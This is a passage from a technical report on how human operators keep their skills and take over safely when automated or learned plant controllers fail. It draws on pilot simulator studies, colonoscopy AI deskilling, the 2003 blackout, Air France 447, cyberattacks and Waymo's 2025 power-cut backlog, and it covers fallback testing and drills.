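Studies also disagree about whether people retain continuous skills, such as holding a level steady, better than skills that follow fixed steps, such as starting up a unit. Older reviews concluded that they do. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because most of the continuous tasks in their sample were also mental ones, but the later workplace analysis agreed with the older reviews. Tatel adds that people get many chances to relearn a continuous task during the test itself, which would make their retention look better than it was. An operator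 taking over a column benefits from this relearning if the plant can tolerate the first few poor corrections.

Tatel's meta-analysis includes only tasks with a physical component, so it can't show how quickly people lose the ability to diagnose a fault. The best evidence on that comes from aviation.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. Over about five hours, the researchers switched different layers of automation on and off, and a second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

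The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. While arriving at the airport, they strayed by more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes when flying by hand and from 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. During an aborted landing, they did worse with part of the automation than with none. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand while the automatic throttle stayed on, but only 2 of 32 when they controlled everything themselves. An operator who takes manual control of one valve while a learned controller runs the others could face a similar difficulty.

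Navigation was much worse. The researchers asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. All 16 had trained on this method, but none still practised it. Fifteen made at least one significant error. Seven flew past the point for abandoning the landing or called it in the wrong place, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

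The pilots could still tune and follow a beacon, but they failed to keep checking where they were and what came next. Four pilots missed a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. This should worry plant owners who expect a written procedure to make up for lost practice, because these pilots had the procedure in front of them.

The researchers also caused three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they often didn't take the right action. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on the problem, yet 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose in response, but only five added thrust, and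 half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better at any of the three faults than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. Plant drills could have the same weakness, since operators who rehearse the same loss of cooling water every year may be unprepared for a drifting level sensor.

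Nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks before they moved to automated aircraft, so some of them may never have been good at diagnosing instrument faults. Sixteen volunteers are also too few to give precise rates. But the pattern agrees with a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They retained their control of the aircraft well, but their recall of procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

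### Starting up a simulated plant

Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum has run the experiments that most resemble control-room work. Participants operate a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They have three minutes to start the plant, which takes 13 steps, such as opening a valve and waiting for a tank to fill.

In Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, 76 engineering students learned this procedure in two hours and repeated it two weeks later without the manual. In between, about half did four start-ups with the manual as a refresher. The students without a refresher produced about 359 litres of gas on average in their last training run and 138 litres on their first attempt two weeks later, a drop of about 61%. The refresher group fell from 350 to 267 litres, or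 about 24%.

By the third attempt, the groups no longer differed significantly, which is encouraging for any job where people can try again. Two failed attempts took a student six minutes, but in a real plant a failed start-up may damage equipment or take hours to repeat, so the first attempt matters most.

The refresher made no clear difference to the students' scores on a written test about the plant and the procedure. They took the test after five start-ups, which may have reminded everyone of the answers. Still, an owner who checks operators' readiness with a written exam could easily miss a loss of practical skill.

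Kluge and colleagues also put half the students through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel just before the test. This raised their stress hormones but did not measurably reduce their gas output. However, it made them worse at a side task of reporting a tank's level every 50 seconds. An operator under pressure might complete the procedure but miss what is happening elsewhere in the plant.

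Frank and Kluge compared three versions of the start-up in separate experiments with 80 students each. One had a fixed sequence, one branched depending on a temperature, and one required a second sequence in parallel with the main one. The table shows the average litres of gas for students who had no refresher and for those who practised the start-up again after a week.

| Procedure | No refresher: best training run | No refresher: first run two weeks later | Practice refresher: best training run | Practice refresher: first run two weeks later |
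|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 337 | 83 | 329 | 207 |
| Branching | 396 | 19 | 378 | 106 |
| Two in parallel | 490 | 44 | 435 | 294 |

These drops are partly an effect of the scoring. Comparing the best of four training runs with a single later run exaggerates the loss, and a student who got stuck near the end produced little or no gas even after doing most of the steps correctly. The loss looks less extreme when measured by mistakes. Without a refresher, students on the branching procedure made 25% of the possible mistakes in training and 67% two weeks later.

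The branching procedure is the most relevant to a fallback, because an operator taking over has to read the plant's condition before choosing what to do. At most one of the 19 students who had no refresher can have produced the 100 litres that counted as success in training. For their refresher, another 18 students answered questions about the procedure, put its steps in order and found errors in it, but didn't run the simulated plant. None of them produced more than 12 litres. The same kind of rehearsal seemed to help much more with the parallel procedure, but it looks like a risky substitute for practice.

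All these students were beginners with two hours of training, and a veteran operator would surely forget more slowly. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which kinds of task people get worse at without practice than about how many weeks an experienced crew can go without it.

### Losing track of the plant

An operator who has lost no skill can still be unready to take over. Someone who has watched a screen all night may have only a vague idea of what the plant has been doing. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". It can develop within a single shift, and it should pass once the operator has caught up.

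In an experiment where an expert system automated a navigation task, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the system failed. How much control they had kept before the failure was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses keeping operators involved by using levels of automation between full manual and full automatic control.

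Awareness and long-term skill may be connected. Casner and colleagues asked their pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose thoughts wandered most made more navigation errors without the computer and took longer to recover from the false airspeed readings. One explanation is that following the automation closely is a form of practice, and that pilots who stop doing it slowly lose the skill. But the study shows only a correlation, and some pilots may be less attentive with or without automation.

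### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The most direct evidence on how working with a learned system affects operators' skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied what happened to colonoscopies done without AI after four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

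The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or large. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop.

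AI may not have caused the whole drop, because the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search for growths, so nobody can check whether they did. Zhou also notes that differences between the patients may remain after the adjustment, and that detection was low even before the tool arrived. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates, so part of the drop could be chance highs returning to normal.

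The examinations with AI give another reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop in unaided detection. A randomised trial had found that this device improves detection by about 20% in relative terms, so if the doctors' skill and the mix of patients had stayed the same, detection with AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI before the tool arrived. The doctors may have become worse even with help, but it seems at least as likely that the new patients had fewer adenomas or that everyone was rushing. Either would also explain part of the drop in unaided detection.

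Even if the effect is real, it probably isn't ordinary forgetting. Doctors with 28 years of experience are unlikely to forget how to find an adenoma in three months, especially since the centres switched the tool on or off by date and the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter to the journal, cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something.

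For a plant, this would mean that regular days without the learned controller may not protect an operator's judgement about when to intervene. An operator who runs the column by hand every other day could still get used to waiting for an alarm on the days between. Manual skill would presumably survive that schedule much better than judgement would.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest, such as examining parts of the bowel that are hard to see. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. This fairly describes a good deployment, but the study contains no sign that the doctors gained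 elsewhere. For example, they found no more advanced adenomas than before. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### From cockpits and clinics to control rooms

Skill loss is probably worse among process operators than among pilots. Even an automated airline flight includes a departure and an arrival, and the pilots in Casner's study had flown more than 600 hours in the previous year. An operator who supervises a reliable learned controller may not face a serious upset for years.

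Manual control also takes more thought in a control room than in a cockpit. A pilot who moves the controls sees the aircraft respond almost at once. At Yokkaichi, an operator used to adjust two valves and then judge the result about 15 minutes later. The operator had to predict what the column would do, and the weather or the feed could change in the meantime. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes the same difficulty in plants with model-based control, where operators have to keep several interacting variables in mind, anticipate how fast each will change and choose the right moment to act. The encouraging findings about hand-flying may therefore apply to physically moving a valve, which was never difficult, but much less to deciding how far to move it.

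Slowness also helps, because in many plants the operator has time to open a manual, phone a colleague or try a small correction and see what happens. Kluge's students had none of these options but still recovered within three attempts. Three attempts take nine minutes in the simulator, but 45 minutes on a column that needs adjusting every 15 minutes. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how far the level drifts in the meantime.

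The type of fallback determines which skill losses matter. In a cooling plant where the old rules take over automatically, operators hardly need hand skill, but they still have to recognise when the learned controller is misbehaving and check that the old rules are working. Grid operators need very little hand skill to switch a line, but choosing which line to switch takes a lot of diagnosis. A crew like Yokkaichi's needs all four abilities at once. The research suggests that diagnostic skill fades faster than hand skill, so a test in which operators only control a steady column by hand could give an owner too much confidence.

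### Recruits who never ran the plant by hand

Operators who joined after the learned controller took over never learned manual control, so they need a different remedy from operators whose skill has faded. A refresher helps people recover a skill they once knew well. The typist who had not typed for 25 years could relearn quickly because he had once practised daily for months.

The reassuring results about experienced people don't cover recruits. All 16 of Casner's pilots reported a lot of early training in hand-flying. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume this initial mastery and may not hold if airlines reduce early training. The Polish endoscopists had at least eight years of experience. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who learn with AI may never learn to search the way the best endoscopists do, but Budzyń and colleagues reply that evidence on less experienced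 doctors is still scarce.

An average score can hide the difference between the two groups. Suppose a plant tests its crew on a simulator, and five veterans score 80 out of 100 while five recruits score 20. The veterans are still fairly skilled, but the recruits need the full course that their predecessors had. If the plant looked only at the average of 50, it might conclude that the whole crew had lost half its skill and needed a refresher.

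That course also becomes harder to provide over time, because the veterans who could teach it retire and those who remain may be out of practice. They can probably still explain how the column behaves in cold weather, but they may be less able to demonstrate a smooth recovery. This is a reason to train recruits while the veterans' skill is fresh, even if nobody expects the learned controller to fail.

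Simulators can supply some of the missing experience. *What should I do now?* reports a field study in which 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergency tasks in virtual reality. They made fewer errors and responded faster. The sample is small, but it consisted of people entering the industry rather than university students. According to the same paper, the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

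### What operators gain from a learned controller

Accounts from Google and Yokkaichi suggest that some operators also learn from the machine. Both accounts come from the companies involved, neither of which has published a test of how well its operators do without the AI. But they are plausible, because a learned controller tries combinations that a cautious person would avoid, and anyone can study the results.

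Watching the AI control the plant probably improves operators' knowledge of how it works more than their manual or diagnostic skill. That knowledge would still help them when working by hand. But if the AI was compensating for a bad sensor, operators could learn the wrong lesson.

Relief from routine work could help too, depending on what people do with the time. An operator freed from adjusting valves might inspect pumps, follow up odd readings or talk to the maintenance crew, all of which build the knowledge needed to diagnose problems. Casner's pilots could have used their spare time to follow the flight more closely, but many spent part of it thinking about something else. Owners probably have to give operators specific tasks for that time if they want it to improve the operators' understanding of the plant.

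Well-learned skills can last a long time, which is the best reason for optimism. Pilots who almost never flew without automation could still do it, though a little rustily. A veteran who ran the Yokkaichi column for ten years would probably be clumsy for the first few rounds and then recover much of the old ability. Someone who had only six months in the job when the AI took over would be in a much weaker position, although a training record would show both as qualified to run the column by hand.

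## Handing control to people: alarms, procedures and staffing

An operator who has kept every skill can still fail as a fallback, because taking over involves more than controlling the plant. The operator has to notice that the automatic system has stopped or gone wrong, understand what the plant is doing, find the procedure that applies, carry it out, and confirm that it worked. All five steps have to fit into the time before the plant becomes unrecoverable:

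t_notice + t_understand + t_procedure + t_act + t_confirm ≤ t_available

Suppose a column can run unattended for 15 minutes. If the operator takes six minutes to realise that the learned controller has frozen, and four more to work out whether the level is rising or falling, only five minutes remain to respond. Simulator practice may not shorten the first six minutes much, because trainees usually know that something is about to go wrong.

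Every step of handing control to people tends to take longer after years of smooth running. Staff stop trusting noisy alarms, procedures go out of date as equipment changes, people forget who is allowed to switch off the controller, and owners cut crews because the plant rarely needs them.

Almost no public record exists of people taking over from a learned controller in an industrial plant. Of the cases below, only Waymo's driverless cars involve learned control. The others involve an ordinary autopilot, alarm software and attacks on computers. They are analogies, but the people in them had to go through the same steps as operators taking over from a learned controller would.

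### Noticing that something has failed

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran their part of the grid for almost an hour and a half without realising that their alarms were not working. That afternoon a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs what happened in the control room.

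The alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event until the program's memory for incoming data overflowed, and the operators received no more alarms. An alarm system can be set up to warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not, so the failure looked the same to the operators as a period with nothing to report.

When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup server, as designed. But the alarm program moved in its stalled state, and the backup server failed 13 minutes later. A standby computer for a learned controller could have the same weakness if it copies the controller's memory along with the program, because it may copy the fault too.

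The servers paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who began repairs without telling the control room. The operators first reported the alarm problem to IT at 15:42. By then the company had lost three major transmission lines to overgrown trees. The cascade that caused the wider blackout began about 24 minutes later.

Too many alarms can hide a problem, just as too few can. The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened, but its operators missed them. The operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and often needed a second look-up to see why the line mattered. CISA lists false alarms from AI among the risks to industrial plants, because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

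A learned controller could also make the plant's older alarms less useful. Suppose an alarm sounds when a cooling plant's condenser water falls below the range the old rules used. If the learned controller often runs the water colder, the alarm will sound every cool night until somebody silences it or lowers its limit. Either change is reasonable while the learned controller runs, but if nobody restores the alarm when the old rules take over, operators lose a warning designed for those rules.

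### Understanding the state of the plant

FirstEnergy's operators could still have found out what was happening by going through their screens one by one, because most of their monitoring system was still collecting accurate data. This would have been slow, especially while both servers were down, when a screen could take up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. It was still a usable fallback, but nobody used it because nobody knew it was needed.

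The operators also received warnings from outside the company. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Other callers asked about lost lines and possible overloads, but the operators did not connect the reports. The pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

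NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. This seems right, provided that those people include the ones who designed and maintained the alarm system. The software had failed before and had last received a major update in 1998, and FirstEnergy had already decided to replace it.

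The crew of Air France 447, by contrast, knew at once that the automation had disconnected but never understood what had happened to the aircraft. The flight was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air-accident investigator, describes what followed.

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the co-pilot who was flying took the controls immediately. Eleven seconds later, his colleague said that they had lost the airspeed readings. The fault display did not plainly show that the readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work this out from a list of consequences, which the colleague read out in a disorganised way. Meanwhile, the co-pilot who was flying had raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed. Within a minute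 it was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely.

A stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The left-hand airspeed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the crew had held the aircraft roughly level, the fault would probably have passed with little harm. In plants too, a person who takes over in a hurry can do more damage than the original failure. The best first action may be to hold the present settings, if the plant is stable enough.

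More broadly, the BEA concludes that plans that rely on people assume the crew will first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault, then choose the matching procedure. On Air France 447, poor initial control made the diagnosis harder, and without a diagnosis the crew could not find the procedure. Estimates of the chance of a successful takeover should therefore not treat the steps as independent, because an operator who does badly at the first step is more likely to fail at the next.

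### Finding a procedure that still works

Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither co-pilot called for it. According to their training records, both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. But neither had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude, where the aircraft is harder to handle and the fault looks different.

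Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to use the procedure. Some considered it unnecessary, and some thought it inappropriate at high altitude. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities regarded the risk as under control, partly because those flights had stayed close to their paths and partly because a procedure existed. Nobody could see from the incident reports that pilots were repeatedly failing to apply it.

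A plant could miss the same warning if its log records only outcomes. Suppose operators take over from a learned controller four times in two years, and each time the level settles within half an hour. The log would show four successes even if nobody opened the procedure and the weather was mild every time. A more useful log would record which steps the operators took and which instructions they ignored.

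Procedures also go out of date when the plant changes. People who use a procedure daily find and correct its mistakes, but mistakes in an unused one remain. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a manual takeover has 20 steps, and each step has a 2% chance per year of becoming wrong because of a new pump, a renamed screen or a changed limit. The chance that the whole procedure is still correct after five years is only about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a single wrong step could stop an operator in the middle of a takeover.

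CISA recommends writing clear procedures for AI-related operations and incidents, and adding steps for bypassing or replacing a failed AI system to existing safety and incident plans. These steps probably need their own page in the plant's manual, because the learned controller may leave the plant in a state that the old manual procedure does not cover.

### Who may take control

The captain of Air France 447 had gone to rest a few minutes before the autopilot disconnected, without clearly saying which co-pilot was his deputy. He had implied that it was the one flying, who had 2,936 hours of experience, while his colleague had 6,547. Later the more experienced pilot took over the controls, and the other took them back almost at once. Neither announced the change. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The BEA concluded that by then it was doubtless too late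 to recover.

FirstEnergy split knowledge and authority in another way. Its IT staff knew that the servers had failed, but the operators running the grid did not. When the two groups finally discussed a full restart at 15:42, the operators decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and a restart would have left them with even less information for an unknown length of time. That choice was defensible, but a restart would have been much easier an hour earlier.

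A plant with a learned controller may have more people to coordinate. The vendor's engineers might see from the model's outputs that it is failing, the IT department looks after the network, and the operator is responsible for the plant. CISA advises owners to define each party's role and to specify in contracts when AI features can be switched off, with the operator keeping control. Operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, which suggests that formal permission is not quite enough. They might act sooner if the plant's managers made it clear that nobody would criticise them for an unnecessary switch-off.

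### Working by hand

Manual operation worked fairly well after two cyberattacks. On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and used the companies' control systems to open circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within several hours.

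This fallback worked because the breakers could still be operated locally and the companies had people who knew how to do it. It also helped that the fault was obvious, because an operator who sees breakers opening by themselves can quickly decide that the control system can't be trusted. A learned controller that slowly pushes a plant in the wrong direction would give operators a much weaker sign of a fault.

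In March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company isolated its plants and switched to manual operation where it could. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, but its business making shaped aluminium products initially lost much of its output. At some plants, retired workers came back to help run the lines the old way.

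The retired workers had kept enough skill to be useful, which is encouraging and fits the evidence that well-practised skills last. But it is worrying that the company's fallback depended partly on people it no longer employed. If the attack had come ten years later, they might have moved away or forgotten more. A plant that has run under a learned controller for 15 years may have no such workers left to call on.

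### Confirming that it worked

At 15:08 FirstEnergy's IT staff finished restarting the main server. Their diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they concluded they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen, so it produced no alarms. If the IT staff had asked an operator whether alarms were arriving, they would have learned this more than half an hour before the control room raised the problem.

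An analyst at MISO switched off the automatic schedule of a program that estimates the state of the grid so that he could correct a fault. He fixed it but forgot to switch the schedule back on before going to lunch. Other data problems followed, and MISO lacked effective early warning for nearly four hours, until about two minutes before the cascade began. Anyone who pauses a learned controller or its monitor could easily make the same mistake.

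Sometimes the plant's signals mislead the person who is checking. The stall warning on Air France 447 depended on a sensor whose readings the computers ignored when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the aircraft became too slow. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

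Plants often suppress alarms when a machine is off or a reading is out of range, which could mislead operators in a similar way. If a low-pressure alarm is active only while a pump is running, restarting the pump may set off the alarm and make a correct action look like a mistake. Operators need to know about such alarms in advance. CISA also suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as their own senses or a separate temperature or vibration sensor. The same habit would help them check the results of their own actions.

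### Waymo's remote staff in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis whose software relies heavily on machine learning. When the software has low confidence about what to do, the car can stop and send a question to staff at a remote centre. The staff answer and give guidance, but the software still controls the car. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars sent more requests for help than the staff could handle.

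The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and usually did. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. These requests formed a backlog, and cars waited at junctions that were already congested.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a January filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals had gone dark by noon, but the company found no notable difficulty in the first few hours. At about 17:00, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

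KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both later referred mistakenly to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure counts stops, about two per car, and Waymo points out that it includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, which would matter more than their number.

The city's records show more disruption in the first few hours than Waymo's account does. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, reports that a Waymo car was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation at 14:20, and that they had to spend time moving it. Later, a disabled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine. The agency counted 42 incidents involving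 driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six reported on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service.

A second human backup, Waymo's telephone line for emergency services, also failed. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

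Waymo's fleet had grown, but its procedure for asking a person to confirm had not changed. Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was adjusting them to its current scale. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. KQED reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or roughly 43 cars per operator, and fewer operators may be on duty at any one time. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars when city supervisors asked for it.

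Such a system can become overloaded with little warning. In a made-up example, 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 42 a minute, demand is only 5% above capacity, but the backlog grows by two cars every minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait nearly three minutes.

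Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But the two are connected, because the software determined how often the cars asked for help. Most of Waymo's reported changes address these requests. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Waymo told the city that it had also improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but gave no numbers.

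Reducing the number of questions is probably the better remedy for another power cut, but it may help less in an emergency such as an earthquake that blocks roads and damages the mobile network. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. More staff may not be enough either. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular cars first. An operator who handles each car separately might answer every question promptly and still leave the street blocked.

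### Staffing for faults that coincide

The same problem can arise when one company runs many plants from a shared control room. Suppose a learned controller in the cloud runs 20 sites, and three operators are on duty to take over when it fails. Each site needs ten minutes of an operator's attention and must be stable within 20 minutes of the fault.

If sites fail independently, a manager might reasonably ask why there are three operators. If each site needs a manual takeover once a month, the takeovers would take 200 minutes a month, less than 0.5% of one operator's time on duty. A second site would need help within 20 minutes of the first in under 1% of cases.

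Then a fault in the cloud service returns all 20 sites to manual control at once. Each operator can stabilise two sites in 20 minutes, so the team stabilises six in time and is too late for the other 14. The last sites would not be under control until 70 minutes after the fault.

Even the figure of six assumes that everything else goes well. Small delays have large effects, because an operator who can't finish a second site in time saves only one.

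| Situation | Sites stabilised within 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| Three operators, 10 minutes per site | 6 of 20 |
| One operator is absent | 4 of 20 |
| The operators take 5 minutes to notice the fault | 3 of 20 |
| Each site takes 12 minutes because the operators are out of practice | 3 of 20 |
| All three problems together | 2 of 20 |

Hiring enough people is expensive. Stabilising all 20 sites in time would take ten operators on duty. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week (168 ÷ 40), so ten posts need 42 people, compared with about 13 for three posts. Few owners would pay for that to cover a fault they may see once in several years, and the additional operators would have very little to do between faults.

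It is usually cheaper to lengthen the time a site can hold steady, or to reduce the number of sites that return to manual control at once, than to add operators. If basic control loops or the old rules can hold a site steady for 70 minutes, three operators are enough. If engineers divide the sites into four groups of five that share no servers, network links or software updates, a single fault returns only five sites to manual control, which the team can handle. Sending the same update to all four groups on the same night would remove that protection.

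The operators also need to know which sites to save first. Without an agreed order, they will probably start with the alarm at the top of the screen, even if that site could have waited. The right order depends on how fast each site drifts and how much harm it could do, and both can change whenever engineers modify a plant or add a new one. Each time the learned controller takes on another site, somebody therefore has to revise the order and recalculate how many sites the crew can cover.

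## Keeping a fallback working: tests, drills, rules and cost

Backup rules, manual skill and takeover procedures decay largely because nobody uses them, so the natural remedy is to use them on purpose. The cheapest ways to do this don't affect the plant at all, but the most realistic ones put a working plant at some risk.

### Running the old rules in parallel

A legacy controller can keep running in the background, reading the live sensors and calculating commands that never reach the equipment. This costs very little and catches many dormant failures within minutes, such as a crashed program, a missing sensor reading, or a temperature sent in Celsius when the rules use Fahrenheit.

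The learned controller ought to make different choices from the old rules, so a disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. To check the installed rules, engineers can give a clean copy the same readings and compare the two sets of commands. If the commands differ, somebody has altered the installed rules, perhaps by accident. This comparison doesn't test whether the rules still suit the plant.

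A cooling plant's sequence of operations (SOO) can also register false equipment faults while it runs in the background. If it commands a second chiller to start, the chiller stays off because the SOO is not in control, so the SOO may mark it as failed and call for a third. After an hour, it could have marked half the plant as failed. Engineers can avoid this by feeding the SOO the actual running status of each machine, much as an idle PID controller tracks the active one. They can then see what the SOO would do at each moment, but not how it would run the plant over a day.

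A controller without authority also doesn't affect the measurements it receives, so a rule that would switch a chiller on and off every 20 minutes can look sensible while something else is controlling the water temperature. Parallel running therefore tests the calculations but not the valves, the transfer of control or the people.

### Simulator tests

A simulator can test the legacy controller under conditions that nobody would create in a live plant, such as a failed chiller in the hottest week of the year. CISA recommends testing an AI system first with simple tests on separate equipment, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and finally in the live plant. The same order would suit a fallback, although the guidance applies it only to the AI.

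Simulators can also show whether the learned controller has been taking the plant into states that the legacy controller can't handle. Engineers could pick 100 random moments from the previous month's records, start the simulator from the plant's state at each one and hand control to the legacy controller. If it recovers every time, it can probably handle at least 97% of the states the plant was in that month, because a controller that failed in 3% of them would pass all 100 tests only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

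That conclusion depends on the simulator being accurate. A simulator built before the learned controller arrived won't include a replacement pump installed since then, so it needs updating too. A normal month also contains few emergencies, but a real fallback is more likely than a random moment to begin in an unusual state.

Operators can practise most safely on a simulator. The refresher experiments suggest that running the simulated plant helps much more than answering questions about it, at least for procedures that branch. But a simulator can't show whether a valve in the real plant is sticking.

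### Scheduled periods without the learned controller

In a scheduled test, operators switch the learned controller off at an agreed time, let the fallback run the real plant for a while, and then switch the learned controller back on, so each test covers the transfer in both directions. Engineers can record how far the temperatures moved, which machines started and how long the plant took to settle. The Trane paper does not give this information.

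The test has to outlast the learned controller's influence. If that influence lasts about two hours, the time the Trane engineers allowed for it, a two-hour test would end just as the SOO's own performance became visible. A full day is better because it includes the afternoon peak and the quiet night, so the SOO has to turn machines on and off. At Yokkaichi, an eight-hour shift would give one crew 32 rounds of valve adjustments.

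A mild day is the right time to first test a fallback, but passing that test doesn't prove the fallback will work on hot days. After it passes, the owner could schedule another test in warm weather, with every chiller available, and decide beforehand at what temperature to stop the test.

Staff know when a scheduled test is coming, so the most experienced operator may take the shift, and an engineer will probably be in the room. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how a junior crew would cope at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

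### Unannounced drills

An unannounced drill measures how long operators take to notice and understand a failure. Switching off the learned controller makes the drill too easy, because that usually sets off an alarm. Freezing its outputs at their last values is closer to FirstEnergy's silent alarm failure in 2003. Engineers can then measure how long an automatic trigger or an operator takes to respond.

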